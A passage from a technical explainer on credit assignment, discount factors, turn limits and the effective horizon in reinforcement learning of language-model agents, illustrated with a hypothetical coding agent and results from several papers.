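A second version for longer answers samples attempts as a tree, so that the continuations used to estimate values also serve as training data. On MATH500, it scored 73.6% against GRPO's 62.0% with a limit of 2,000 tokens per response, but only 84.8% against 84.0% with a limit of 32,000, so the model seems mainly to have learned to reach its answers sooner.

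The version with separate continuations would take a lot of compute for the coding agent. Nine continuations from the start of every turn come to about 3.7 million tokens for each 20,000-token attempt, and each continuation needs its own copy of the repository. Nine is also too few to measure the rise from 0.3 to 0.5 in turn 12 precisely, because its standard error would be 0.23.

*Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2025) avoids the extra sampling by using the group of attempts that GRPO already samples. Its method, TEMPO, estimates the value of a prefix as the average result of the attempts that share it, and adds the change in this value to GRPO's advantage. The change is zero except where attempts diverge. At those forks, it alters the estimate and also adds weight, because GRPO's advantage already credits the same choice. Accuracy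 on MATH rose from 87.6% to 91.0% for a 4B model and from 82.4% to 87.0% for a 1.7B model.

The coding agent's eight attempts would probably diverge within the first few dozen tokens. After that, no two would share a prefix, so the choice of file in turn 12 would get ordinary GRPO credit.

### An estimate that becomes a weight

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, use the same log-odds update as Wang and colleagues' critic, but without training a critic. They estimate each token's contribution as

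log λ_t = log π(a_t | s_t, correct answer) − log π(a_t | s_t)

This λ is a probability ratio, unrelated to the λ in GAE. It measures how much more likely the model would be to write the token if it had the correct answer in its prompt. The starting probability is the group's pass rate after adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure, which gives 3/10 for the coding agent. A token's advantage is the change in the running probability V_t. This is approximately V_t(1 − V_t) · log λ_t, so it is small once V_t is close to 0 or 1.

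So far, this is a new estimate for the same objective. The method then replaces the sign of each advantage with the sign of GRPO's, so every token in a passing attempt counts as good and every token in a failing one counts as bad. Only the sizes still come from the Bayesian estimate, so in practice the method reweights tokens, and the weights no longer give an unbiased update. In turn 12, the advantage would be 0.2 for the right file and −0.2 for the wrong one. After the sign change, the right file's advantage averages 0, because attempts with that file pass half the time, and the wrong file's averages −0.16. Training would still favour the right file, but the gap would be 0.16 instead of 0.4.

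The sign change was still the most important component in the experiments. A 4B model scored 49.5% on AIME 2024 with it and 43.0% without it, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. The raw ratios reward tokens that merely resemble the correct answer, even in failed attempts. The method's lead over GRPO grew from 0.7 points on responses of up to 256 tokens to 10.8 points on those over 1,024, although the estimated probabilities became less accurate on longer responses. None of these experiments involved an agent. The coding agent's tests return only a pass or a fail, with no answer to put in the prompt, so its developers would need something like a reference patch.

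## Measuring the horizon in environment steps

The coding agent's environment responds once per turn, regardless of how many tokens the agent writes, so some training code measures delay in turns instead of tokens. To express the horizon in turns, a developer needs to know what counts as one action in the code, how much discounting is applied between actions, and whether all 40 turns belong to the same episode.

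### What counts as one action

*GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), which presents a library of training environments for agents, describes three ways to divide an agent's run into actions. The table applies them to the coding agent.

| One action is | Actions in the run | What can differ within the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A token | 20,000 | Discount, reward and credit for each token |
| A response | 40 | Discount, reward and credit for each turn |
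| The whole interaction | 1 | Nothing |

When each token is an action, the code needs a reward for every token, and nobody knows how to score most tokens individually. Successful projects have mostly kept the usual single reward at the end.

If each response counts as one action, a maths problem answered in one response is an episode of length 1, which suits GRPO. An agent's run has more turns, and comparing several attempts at every turn would mean sampling several continuations from each one. In the GEM paper, Liu, Sims and colleagues rule this out because the number of continuations grows exponentially. They instead use the discounted return from each turn, normalized over all the turns in the batch. The growth is exponential if every continuation branches again, but the segment method from the previous section samples continuations only from points along one attempt, so their number grows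 in proportion to the number of turns.

If the whole interaction is treated as one action, GRPO applies directly, and the test result counts in full for everything the agent wrote, as in the previous section. Liu, Sims and colleagues name two drawbacks. The code can't reward individual turns, and it fixes gamma at 1, so the agent has no incentive to finish quickly. A developer can still discount the final score, which makes the second drawback less serious.

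Although turns and tokens give the same undiscounted return, some evidence suggests that turns are the more natural unit for assigning credit. Ren and colleagues examined a critic's predictions in 2,048 runs of a search agent. In the median run, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation in those predictions. This result comes from one critic in one training run, and a critic's predictions can be far from the real success rates.

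### Converting a per-turn discount into tokens

If the code multiplies the reward by γ for each turn of delay, and a turn averages L tokens, then

horizon in turns = 1/(1 − γ)

horizon in tokens ≈ L/(1 − γ)

matching discount per token = γ^(1/L)

For the coding agent, a discount of 0.95 per turn gives a horizon of 20 turns, or 10,000 tokens. The first of the 40 turns is 39 turns before the test result, so it gets 0.95^39 ≈ 0.135 of the reward. The matching per-token discount is about 0.9999.

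| Gamma per turn | Horizon in turns | Horizon in tokens | Matching gamma per token | Weight at the first of 40 turns | Weight at the first of 3 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50,000 | 0.99998 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.135 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.9998 | 0.016 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.9986 | 2 × 10^−12 | 0.25 |

A per-turn discount matches a per-token discount exactly only when every turn has the same length. The per-turn discount shrinks later rewards by the same factor whether a turn has 50 tokens or 5,000, so an agent can reduce the total discount by thinking longer in each turn or putting several commands into one response. A per-token discount removes that option, but it also shrinks later rewards more when the agent spends more tokens on reasoning.

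The more serious mistake is to apply a per-turn discount factor to each token, which would cut the horizon at 0.95 from 20 turns to 20 tokens.

Code can also discount in both units at once. *MARFT* (Liao, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a framework for training teams of language model agents, defines one discount for each environment step and another for each token inside a response. The weight of a later reward is the product of the two. If the coding agent's developers set 0.95 per turn and 0.9999 per token, the test result would have a weight of 0.135 × 0.136, or about 0.018, at the first token. *MARFT* sets the token discount to 1 because a lower value makes a reward's weight depend on response length, which can change which policy is best. The values at the boundaries between actions are then the same as if each response were a single step.

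### How developers use it

Kimi-Researcher, a web research agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes an average of 23 reasoning steps per task. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), step i of a correct run with T steps gets a reward of

r · γ^(T − i)

where r is the reward for the outcome. If two runs are both correct, the shorter one gives more reward to its opening steps, which is meant to teach the agent to explore efficiently. Moonshot AI gives no value for gamma. At 0.95, the first of 23 steps would get 0.32 of the reward.

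The discount applies only to correct runs, which matters if failures score below zero. Discounting a penalty of −1 would shrink it for the early steps of a long failure, so the agent could reduce its penalty by prolonging a failed attempt.

GTPO (group turn policy optimization) also computes a discounted return for each turn. Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, trained a 7B model to solve maths problems by writing and running code, with at most three turns per problem. They tried four values of gamma and measured the average score on MATH500 and AIME 2024:

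| Gamma per turn | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 45.39% |
| 0.7 | 45.14% |
| 0.9 | 46.86% |
| 1 | 46.18% |

The GTPO paper concludes that gamma = 0.9 is best, but the comparison doesn't seem fair. GTPO also gives wrong answers partial credit when their code resembles that of correct attempts. The run at 0.9 had this partial credit, but the scores for gamma = 1 are identical to those the paper reports for a run without it. When neither run had partial credit, discounting lowered the average from 46.18% to 45.29%. With three turns, the discount could hardly have made a large difference anyway.

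GTPO and the GEM algorithm both subtract the average return of all turns in the batch, which weakens the signal for early turns in long runs. Suppose the batch is the coding agent's eight attempts, two of which passed, with a gamma of 0.95. The average return is 0.109, so the first turn of a passing attempt gets 0.135 − 0.109 = +0.026 and the last turn gets +0.891. If three attempts had passed, the average would be 0.163 and the first turn of each passing attempt would get −0.028. The update would still be in the right direction on average, because the first turns of failing attempts would get −0.163. But training would lower the probability of the first turns of successful attempts, and rely on pushing down those of failed attempts harder.

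*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a critic that makes one prediction per turn, at the last token of the user's message or tool output. Generalized advantage estimation then runs over turns, and every token in a response gets the same advantage. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a gamma of 0.99 and a lambda of 0.9 worked best. For the coding agent, these settings would discount the reward to 0.68 of its full value at the first turn and give a credit window of about nine turns, or 4,600 tokens.

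Li, Zhou and colleagues say that gamma and lambda must both be 1 when the critic works token by token, because any reduction makes early tokens "effectively invisible". For gamma, this fits the conversion above. For lambda, the claim is too strong, since Yuan and colleagues got good results with a lambda of 0.95 for the policy when the critic learned from the full return. The gain from using a turn-level critic depended on the task. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a 7B model's average reward was 3.74 with the turn-level critic and 2.90 with the token-level one. On WebShop, a 3B model's average reward was 0.75 with the turn-level critic and 0.73 with the token-level one.

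### Where a per-turn discount helps and where it hurts

In one GEM experiment, a 1.7B model had to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, and after each guess it learned whether the number was higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, for which Liu, Sims and colleagues give an optimum of log₂(50), or about 5.6 turns. (A perfect search sometimes finds the number early, so it averages slightly under 5 guesses and never needs more than 6.) The model took fewer turns at lower values of gamma, and it reached the optimum only when gamma was below 1.

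*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) got the opposite result on AppWorld, where an agent uses simulated apps to complete everyday tasks, such as moving one alarm and disabling the others. The method reruns the task's acceptance checks after every turn and rewards the turn for any increase in the share of checks passed. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

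| Model | Gamma = 0.95 | Gamma = 1 | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B | 68.5% | 71.5% | 3.0 points |
| 9B | 68.2% | 78.2% | 10.0 points |
| 35B | 65.1% | 78.7% | 13.5 points |

The gap at 4B is about the size of the variation between runs, but the other two gaps are larger. GiGPO, which compares attempts that reach the same environment state, showed a similar pattern. It uses a discount of 0.95 per turn by default, and removing the discount raised its score by 5.5 points at 9B and 17.4 points at 35B but barely changed it at 4B.

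Ma and colleagues call the cause a length tax, which is the per-turn version of the length penalty described earlier. At a gamma of 0.95, each extra turn reduces the value of all later rewards by 5%, whether the turn is a wasted command or a useful check. When every attempt at a task succeeded, the shortest attempt got the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of cases. Recomputing the credit for the same attempts with gamma at 1 lowered this to between 5% and 16%.

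The tax also sets a price for success. Under a discount, a slower approach scores higher than a faster one only if

p_slow / p_fast > γ^(−extra turns)

where p is the chance of success. At 0.95, one extra turn has to raise the chance of success by about 5% of its current value, and ten extra turns have to raise it by 67%. The hasty coding agent from the section on the discount factor, which takes 20 turns instead of 40, would score as well as the careful one with a pass rate of 9% instead of 25%.

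ProCredit reports results by difficulty, so we can check whether the agents gave up more success than the discount justified. The last column below comes from applying the formula to the drop in the average number of turns. The estimate is rough because it ignores the progress rewards and the averages include failed attempts.

| Model and tasks | Turns, gamma 1 → 0.95 | Success, gamma 1 → 0.95 | Share of success lost | Loss the discount justifies |
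| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, easy | 18.4 → 15.5 | 93.3% → 92.6% | 1% | 14% |
| 4B, medium | 23.9 → 20.2 | 73.8% → 69.0% | 7% | 17% |
| 4B, hard | 33.7 → 29.3 | 20.2% → 17.9% | 11% | 20% |
| 9B, easy | 16.4 → 14.0 | 95.2% → 88.6% | 7% | 12% |
| 9B, medium | 21.5 → 18.0 | 78.7% → 64.8% | 18% | 16% |
| 9B, hard | 31.2 → 24.1 | 19.4% → 9.8% | 49% | 30% |

The 4B model roughly followed the discounted objective, giving up some success for speed. The 9B model's success on hard tasks fell more than the objective can explain. It may have learned to keep its attempts short on easy tasks, where all attempts succeed and differ only in length, and then done the same on hard ones. Another possible cause is that ProCredit adds a discounted term for each turn to an undiscounted term for the whole attempt, so the two terms have different objectives whenever gamma is below 1.

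Discounting can help an agent. *GAGPO* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of a state by averaging the discounted returns of all attempts that reached it, then runs generalized advantage estimation over environment steps. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text environment, a 1.5B model succeeded 93.5% of the time with gamma at 0.95 and 82.7% without discounting (gamma at 1).

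Zhu, Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to noise that builds up when credit travels too far back, but their results make this doubtful. Both runs used a lambda of 0.8, so the credit window was only five steps when gamma was 1. A run with a gamma of 0.95 and a lambda of 1 had a window of 20 steps and still scored 91.7%.

A likelier reason is the way attempts end. An ALFWorld attempt stops when the task is done or after 50 steps, so every failure comes from running out of steps, and an agent that wastes fewer steps fails less often. With gamma at 0.95, a step that leaves the agent in the same state has a negative prediction error, because γV − V is below zero. With gamma at 1, the error is zero, so the wasted step is not penalized. In AppWorld, the agent decides when it is finished, so it can fail by stopping too early or skipping a check.

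A discount should therefore help when wasted steps are the main cause of failure, or when a fast strategy is also the most reliable, as in the guessing game. It should hurt when extra turns improve accuracy. The coding agent is like AppWorld in this respect, because it chooses when to submit its patch, and reading another file or running the tests again can turn a failure into a pass.

### Turn limits and time limits

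Almost every agent setup also has a maximum number of turns, and the reward horizon can't be longer than that. ProCredit stops AppWorld runs at 50 turns, GAGPO stops WebShop runs at 15, and GTPO stops its runs at 3. Liu, Sims and colleagues note that developers who use GRPO often tune this limit to make agents efficient, because GRPO's usual form has no discount to adjust.

A limit also shapes what the model learns. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models with a fixed limit and then tested them with smaller ones in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* The table shows results for a 4B model on a multi-turn programming task with a limit of ten turns. Each figure is the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

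| Model | 25% of the limit | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 34.0% | 43.5% | 47.3% | 48.3% |
| GRPO, fixed limit | 29.2% | 48.0% | 56.0% | 59.0% |
| GRPO, varied limits | 38.1% | 54.3% | 60.5% | 61.2% |

Training with a fixed turn limit improved results when the agent had all its turns, but made them worse when it had only a quarter of them. In states taken from the middle of runs, the trained model's next action was better than the original model's only 47% of the time. After a deliberately inserted error, it was better 67% of the time. The model seems to have learned to recover from mistakes more than to avoid them, which only helps if it has turns left.

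The version with varied limits picks a random limit for each task, tells the model how many turns remain, and gives no reward to runs that exceed the limit. This rewards speed only when the limit is tight, so the model can still use long solutions when it has time for them. The setup therefore has a range of horizons, which reporting only the maximum would hide.

As with a token limit, the code can either use the critic's prediction in place of the rewards after a turn limit or count those rewards as zero. GEM's interface, like those of many older reinforcement learning libraries, has separate flags for an episode that *terminated* because the task ended and one that was *truncated* by an outside limit. Suppose a limit stops the coding agent at turn 30, when the critic predicts a 30% chance of passing. If the code records a truncation and uses the critic's prediction, the last turn's return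 is 0.3. If it records a termination without running the tests, the return is 0. Recording a termination is reasonable if the agent will face the same limit in use and knows how many turns it has left.

Some setups limit clock time instead. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to reproduce machine learning papers, a task that can take more than 12 hours. Training starts with a shorter timeout, such as 2 hours, and lengthens it in stages. When the time runs out, a judge model scores whatever code the agent has written, so an unfinished run can still earn a partial reward. The timeout sets the reward horizon, so an experiment that would finish in hour five can't affect the reward in a 2-hour run. The agent's average score on PaperBench, a benchmark of papers to reproduce, rose from 55.9 to 62.6 with this training.

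A time limit also makes the horizon in turns depend on how fast the machines run. If the coding agent's turns took 30 seconds each, a 20-minute limit would allow all 40 turns. If a busy server doubled that time, the same limit would end the run at turn 20.

### Runs that become several training sequences

Long runs often exceed the amount of text a model can read at once. Moonshot AI reports that a research agent without memory management can hit this limit within ten iterations. Kimi-Researcher's context manager keeps important information and discards unneeded documents, which lets a run continue past 50 iterations. KLong instead cuts each run into overlapping pieces and repeats the task description at the start of each one.

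In both cases, the model's input at a late turn no longer contains the whole run, so the training code may store one run as several sequences. The reward horizon then depends on whether the code still treats those sequences as one episode. Suppose the coding agent summarizes its work after turn 25 and does the last 15 turns with only the summary to read. The table shows the weight the test result would have at different turns.

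| What the code does | Turn 1 | Turn 25 | Turn 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the result to both pieces, gamma = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the result only to the last piece | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Discounts by 0.95 per turn over the whole run | 0.135 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Gives the result to both pieces, restarts the discount in each | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |

If an episode is split at a summary and only the last piece gets the reward, the first 25 turns get no reward in any attempt. GRPO then has no differences to learn from in those turns, even though the configuration file may set gamma to 1. This affects the summary most, because it is only useful for the turns that follow it. If the model writes its own summaries, training can't teach it which facts to keep unless the reward reaches the first piece.

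Another option is to score each piece separately. If the tests ran after turn 25 as well as at the end, the first piece would have its own reward, and its horizon would be at most 25 turns. A refactoring that broke the build at turn 24 but made the fix possible at turn 38 would then count against the agent. KLong's formula assigns a judge score to each piece and compares it with the average over all pieces of all attempts. The formula labels the judged code by piece as well as by attempt, so it is unclear whether the judge scores the final code, which would keep the horizon at the length of the run, or the code at the end of each piece, which would cut it to the length of a piece.

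Averaging over pieces also changes how much weight attempts and turns get. An attempt split into four pieces counts twice as much towards the average as an attempt split into two. Turns in the overlap between pieces appear twice in the training data, so they get about twice the update unless the code excludes one copy from the loss.

The section on advantage estimation describes a test that compares the advantages for final rewards of 1 and 0. Running this test on a finished attempt that the code has split also shows whether the final reward reaches the earlier pieces. The difference should be plotted against the turn number in the original run, because plotting it against the position within a piece hides the boundaries. With gamma at 1 and no critic, the plot should be flat across all 40 turns, at 1 if the code subtracts no group average and at 7/8 if it subtracts the average of the eight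 attempts' scores. With gamma at 0.95 per turn, it should rise smoothly from 0.135 to 1. A line at zero before turn 26 means the code treats the pieces as separate episodes, and a jump at turn 26 usually means it restarts the discount.

A zero is not conclusive if the code uses a critic, because the critic's prediction at the end of the first piece can stand in for the later reward. In that case, the critic's training target for turn 25 needs checking. It should include the critic's prediction for the start of the second piece, after the summary. If the target is zero instead, the critic learns to predict no reward after the first piece, and that prediction carries back to every turn before the cut.

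## The effective horizon as a measure of how hard a task is to learn

The settings covered so far determine how far back the coding agent's test result counts, but they don't show how hard it is to learn the behaviour that earns a pass. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) defines the effective horizon, H, to measure that difficulty. H has little to do with Leike's epsilon-effective horizon, which depends only on the discount weights.

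### GORP

The definition of H comes from a simple learning algorithm, GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). It applies to deterministic tasks, where the same actions always lead to the same result. Suppose each attempt lasts T steps and the agent has A possible actions at each step. GORP has two settings, a search depth k and a number of trials m, and it works as follows:

1. At the first step, list every possible sequence of k actions. There are A^k of them.
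2. For each sequence, run m attempts that begin with it and then pick all later actions at random.
3. Average the returns of those m attempts.
4. Find the sequence with the highest average, and keep only its first action.
5. Move to the next step, replay the actions kept so far, and repeat until step T.

GORP therefore runs A^k · m attempts at each of T steps, and each attempt takes T steps, for a total of T²A^k·m. Since m equals A to the power log_A(m), the total can also be written as T²A^(k + log_A m). Laidlaw and colleagues take the exponent as their measure:

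H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k)

Here m_k is the smallest number of trials with which GORP, searching to depth k, finds an optimal policy at least half the time. Suppose a task has four actions. If depth 1 needs 64 trials, H_1 is 1 + 3 = 4. If depth 2 needs 2 trials, H_2 is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so H is 2.5.

In the worst case, any algorithm needs about T·A^T/2 steps, because only one sequence of actions might earn a reward. The number of steps GORP needs is exponential in H instead of T, which is why the researchers call H an *effective* horizon.

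### The gap between the best action and the rest

H is hard to calculate directly, but it has an upper bound. For tasks where no reward is negative and a search depth of k is enough,

H_k ≤ k + max log_A( Q·V* / Δ² ) + log_A( 6 ln(2TA^k) )

When k = 1, Q is the average return after an action if all later actions are random, V* is the best return possible from the state, and Δ is the gap in Q between the best action and the next best. The maximum covers every state that an optimal policy visits, so the hardest decision determines the bound. The gap is squared because halving the difference between two averages quadruples the number of samples needed to tell them apart.

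A search depth of 1 is enough only if random play ranks the next actions correctly, and it doesn't always do so. In one of the paper's constructions, an agent can take a reward of 3/4 at the first step or earn a reward of 1 by completing a long, exact sequence of actions. Random play almost never completes the sequence, so GORP takes the 3/4 unless it searches to the full length of the task.

### Sparse, dense and delayed rewards

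Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the bound with three artificial tasks:

- *Sparse rewards:* one exact sequence of T actions earns 1, and everything else earns 0.
- *Dense rewards:* every correct action earns 1 immediately.
- *Delayed rewards:* the rewards are the same as in the dense task, but they all arrive at the end.

The table gives the bound for four actions, assuming that one wrong action rules out further reward. For the sparse task, the bound is the full length T, because exhaustive search never needs a larger exponent.

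| Task | Delay until the first action's reward, T = 50 | H at T = 50 | H at T = 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse | 49 steps | about 50 | about 500 |
| Dense | none | at most 6.2 | at most 8.1 |
| Delayed | 49 steps | at most 6.2 | at most 8.1 |

Without the logarithmic terms, the bound for the dense and delayed tasks would be 1 at any length. Delay makes no difference because GORP compares total returns. An attempt that starts with the right action and continues at random earns 1.33 on average, and one that starts with a wrong action earns 0, whether the points arrive along the way or at the end.

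An older measure, the *effective planning window*, handles the delayed task poorly. It counts how many steps of future reward an agent has to consider to choose the best action. The window is 1 for the dense task but T for the delayed one, which implies that the delay makes learning exponentially harder.

The sparse and delayed tasks have the same reward horizon, and both give reward only at the end. The delayed task is easier because its final score reflects how far the agent got. For the coding agent, a grader that scores the share of tests passed resembles the delayed task, while an all-or-nothing grader resembles the sparse one. Switching between these graders can greatly change how hard the task is to learn, but the reward horizon stays at 20,000 tokens.

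### Evidence from games and gridworlds

To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen games benchmark and 33 gridworlds from MiniGrid. They limited the games to between 10 and 200 steps, with 3 to 18 actions, and enumerated every reachable state to calculate the bounds exactly. They then ran PPO on each environment for five million steps.

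In 104 of the 155 environments, it was optimal to always choose the action that would score best if all later actions were random. PPO solved 80 of those 104 (77%), but only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

The next table compares several predictions of how many steps PPO needs in the 95 environments it solved. A rank correlation of 1 means the prediction puts the environments in exactly the right order of difficulty. The last column gives the typical factor by which each prediction is off.

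| Prediction based on | Rank correlation with PPO | Median error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst case | 0.24 | 7 × 10^10 |
| States × actions × steps | 0.26 | 20 |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 110,000 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 |
| Steps that DQN needed | 0.77 | 2.3 |

DQN, in the last row, is a different algorithm that learns the value of each action. The effective horizon ranks the environments about as well as a real run of DQN does, but its estimates of the number of steps are much less accurate. The effective horizon also correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed at all in 86% of environments, against 75% for the planning window.

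In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, where the agent has three actions, the bound on the effective horizon H is 10.2. That corresponds to about 180 million steps, compared with about 10^25 from the worst-case formula. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

The results are weaker for reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing the best policy. Across 77 shaped versions of the gridworlds, the change in PPO's sample needs predicted by the effective horizon had a correlation of 0.48 with the real change, compared with 0.20 for the planning window. For DQN, the planning window did better, with a correlation of 0.70 against 0.35 for the effective horizon. Bounds that ignore rewards, and so predict no change, had a smaller median error than either measure for both algorithms. The paper describes the effective horizon as accurate here, which seems too strong.

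### Environments with randomness

GORP returns to exactly the same state over and over, which is impossible when the environment is random. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, therefore define a version that doesn't refer to GORP. With total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is

H = min over k of (k + log_A(1/Δ_k²))

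where Δ_k is the smallest gap at search depth k over all states. They also introduce a new algorithm, SQIRL, which explores at random like GORP but trains a neural network to predict returns, so it can learn from states that it sees only once.

On BRIDGE with "sticky" actions, where the environment has a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action, SQIRL solved 69 of the 155 environments, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for GORP. It solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved and none of those where both failed. The number of samples it needed had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the number PPO needed, compared with only 0.48 for DQN.

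The 0.83 comes from comparing two algorithms that the researchers ran, so it supports the formula only indirectly. They tuned SQIRL's depth and number of trials separately for every environment, and present SQIRL as a tool for understanding other algorithms rather than a replacement for them.

### The coding agent's effective horizon

Applying the bound to the coding agent requires several assumptions. Suppose the environment is deterministic, a search depth of 1 is enough, the model has a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, and the model itself writes the rest of each attempt in place of random play. Take a typical decision where the best token leads to a pass 25% of the time and the next best trails it by 0.001. The best possible return, V*, is 1. The bound is then

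H ≤ 1 + log_A(0.25 × 1 / 0.001²) + log_A(6 ln(2 × 20,000 × 150,000)) ≈ 1 + 1.04 + 0.41 = 2.45

The coding agent needs about 2 × 10^21 tokens (T²A^H), roughly ten trillion times the figure for Freeway, even though its H is only 2.5 and Freeway's is 10.2. The base of the exponent H is A, the number of possible actions, so each unit of H multiplies the total by 3 in Freeway and by 150,000 for the coding agent.

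The base also makes H insensitive to changes in difficulty. If the gap were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the coding agent would need 100 times as many samples, but H would rise by only 0.39.

The same agent gets a different H if its actions are whole commands. Suppose it chooses among 20 commands in each of 40 turns, with the same pass rate and gap. H rises to 6.4, which makes the task look much harder, but learning it takes only about 3.5 × 10^11 turns, or 1.8 × 10^14 tokens, ten million times fewer tokens than before. Two values of H are comparable only if the action sets are the same size. Otherwise, it is better to compare A^H, the number of attempts that GORP runs per step, or the total number of tokens needed.

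None of these totals predicts what a real training run would need. If the task is deterministic, any passing attempt is an optimal sequence of actions. Three attempts take only 60,000 tokens and have a 58% chance of including a pass. The bound is much larger because it includes the sampling needed to identify the single best token at every position, even though many tokens would still allow a pass.

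Three attempts at one bug would also teach the agent little about the next bug. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that H can't capture generalization, the ability to apply what worked in one state to similar states. Generalization is the main reason to train a language model on many tasks, so this limitation matters more for language models than for Atari games.

### What a pretrained starting policy changes

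The calculation for the coding agent relies on pretraining, because a model that wrote uniformly random tokens would not pass a quarter of the time. If the fix required 30 particular tokens and nothing else mattered, that model would face something like the sparse task, with an H of about 30. Learning would take more than 10^160 tokens, compared with 10^21 when the pretrained model finishes each attempt.

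The definition allows for a pretrained starting policy, since GORP can use any exploration policy in its rollouts. Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from policies pretrained on human play or similar environments in 82 BRIDGE environments. They report that H accurately predicted how this changed the number of samples PPO needed. The worst-case bound and the planning window don't depend on the starting policy, so they can't predict the effect of pretraining.

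Pretraining can also make some actions harder to discover. GORP forces every possible action in turn, but a policy-gradient method only learns about actions that the model actually takes. For a variant of GORP that resembles a policy gradient, the bound includes an extra factor:

max over states and actions of 1 / (A · π(a | s))

The factor is 1 for a uniformly random policy and about 6,700 if the pretrained model gives some token a probability of one in a billion. It usually overstates the problem because the maximum covers all tokens, including useless ones, but it is realistic when the agent needs a command that the model almost never writes.

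The search depth needed also depends on the starting policy. Suppose a skilled agent would begin by writing a script to reproduce the bug, but the current model can't make good use of one and passes more often when it edits the code straight away. A search of depth 1 would then favour the immediate edit. Real training can overcome this because the model changes and may learn to use the script, while GORP's rollouts always come from the same policy.

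### When only the number of steps changes

Nobody can enumerate the states of a language model task as BRIDGE does for games, so the evidence on language models comes from varying the length of a task and observing the effect on training. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks with identical decision rules and reasoning that differed only in how many actions success required. In Sudoku, for example, they varied the number of empty cells, according to labindex's *horizon length*, an index page on the study. Longer tasks made training severely unstable. The paper attributes this to exploration, since more steps give the agent more chances to fail, and to credit assignment, since more decisions could explain each result.

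Letting the agent use higher-level actions that bundle several steps helped on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, and web navigation, as did dividing the goal into subgoals. Using higher-level actions resembles the coding agent's switch from tokens to commands, which raised H but reduced the training needed. Models trained on the shorter versions also handled longer ones better at test time, which Kim and colleagues call *horizon generalization*.

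Training on short tasks doesn't always transfer this well. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a 1.7B Qwen3 model learned by imitating correct solutions to 4-step tasks. It solved all of those, but only 25% of 8-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. Accumulated errors caused only part of the drop. When the researchers supplied a correct history up to each step, accuracy on steps after the fourth was still 69% on the 8-step tasks and 50% on the 16-step ones. Training directly on the longer tasks changed the result. This model learned by imitation and Kim's by reinforcement learning, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but this one is a reason to test transfer instead of assuming it.

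### Exponential cost and curricula

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) made long tasks by chaining grade-school math problems from GSM8K, so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. The reward depended only on the last answer. They trained a 3B Qwen2.5 model with Dr. GRPO on chains of up to five problems and compared four ways of choosing the chain length, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the percentage of chains solved.

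| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Five-problem chains only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum, one problem up to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

If mistakes on each problem were independent, the untrained model would have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains (0.828²), but it solved 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains require separate skills, such as keeping track of intermediate values. The curriculum also helped on chain lengths it didn't include. Accuracy on eight-problem chains rose from 0% to 2.2%, and the trained model still outperformed the original when each had 128 attempts per problem.

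Their theory explains why training directly on long chains fails. Let q_j be the chance of getting step j right when all earlier steps are right. The chance of completing h steps is then

s_h = q_1 · q_2 · … · q_h

When the reward comes only at the end and each update uses N attempts, the update's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to N·s_h, where s_h is the success rate on an h-step task. This is because only successful attempts show what works. Keeping the ratio constant requires a batch size proportional to 1/s_h. If each step succeeds half the time, 1/s_h is 32 for 5 steps, about 1,000 for 10 and about a million for 20. Even without noise, the improvement from an update shrinks roughly in proportion to s_h².

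A curriculum moves to a longer chain only after the model has nearly mastered the shorter one. Most attempts then reach the new step, so a small batch is enough to learn it. To finish 20 steps with a 50% success rate, each step has to succeed about 96.5% of the time, which takes a batch size proportional to 1/(1 − 0.965), or about 29. The required batch size grows linearly with chain length instead of exponentially. Rewarding every correct step gives the same linear growth, which is consistent with the gap between the sparse and dense tasks.

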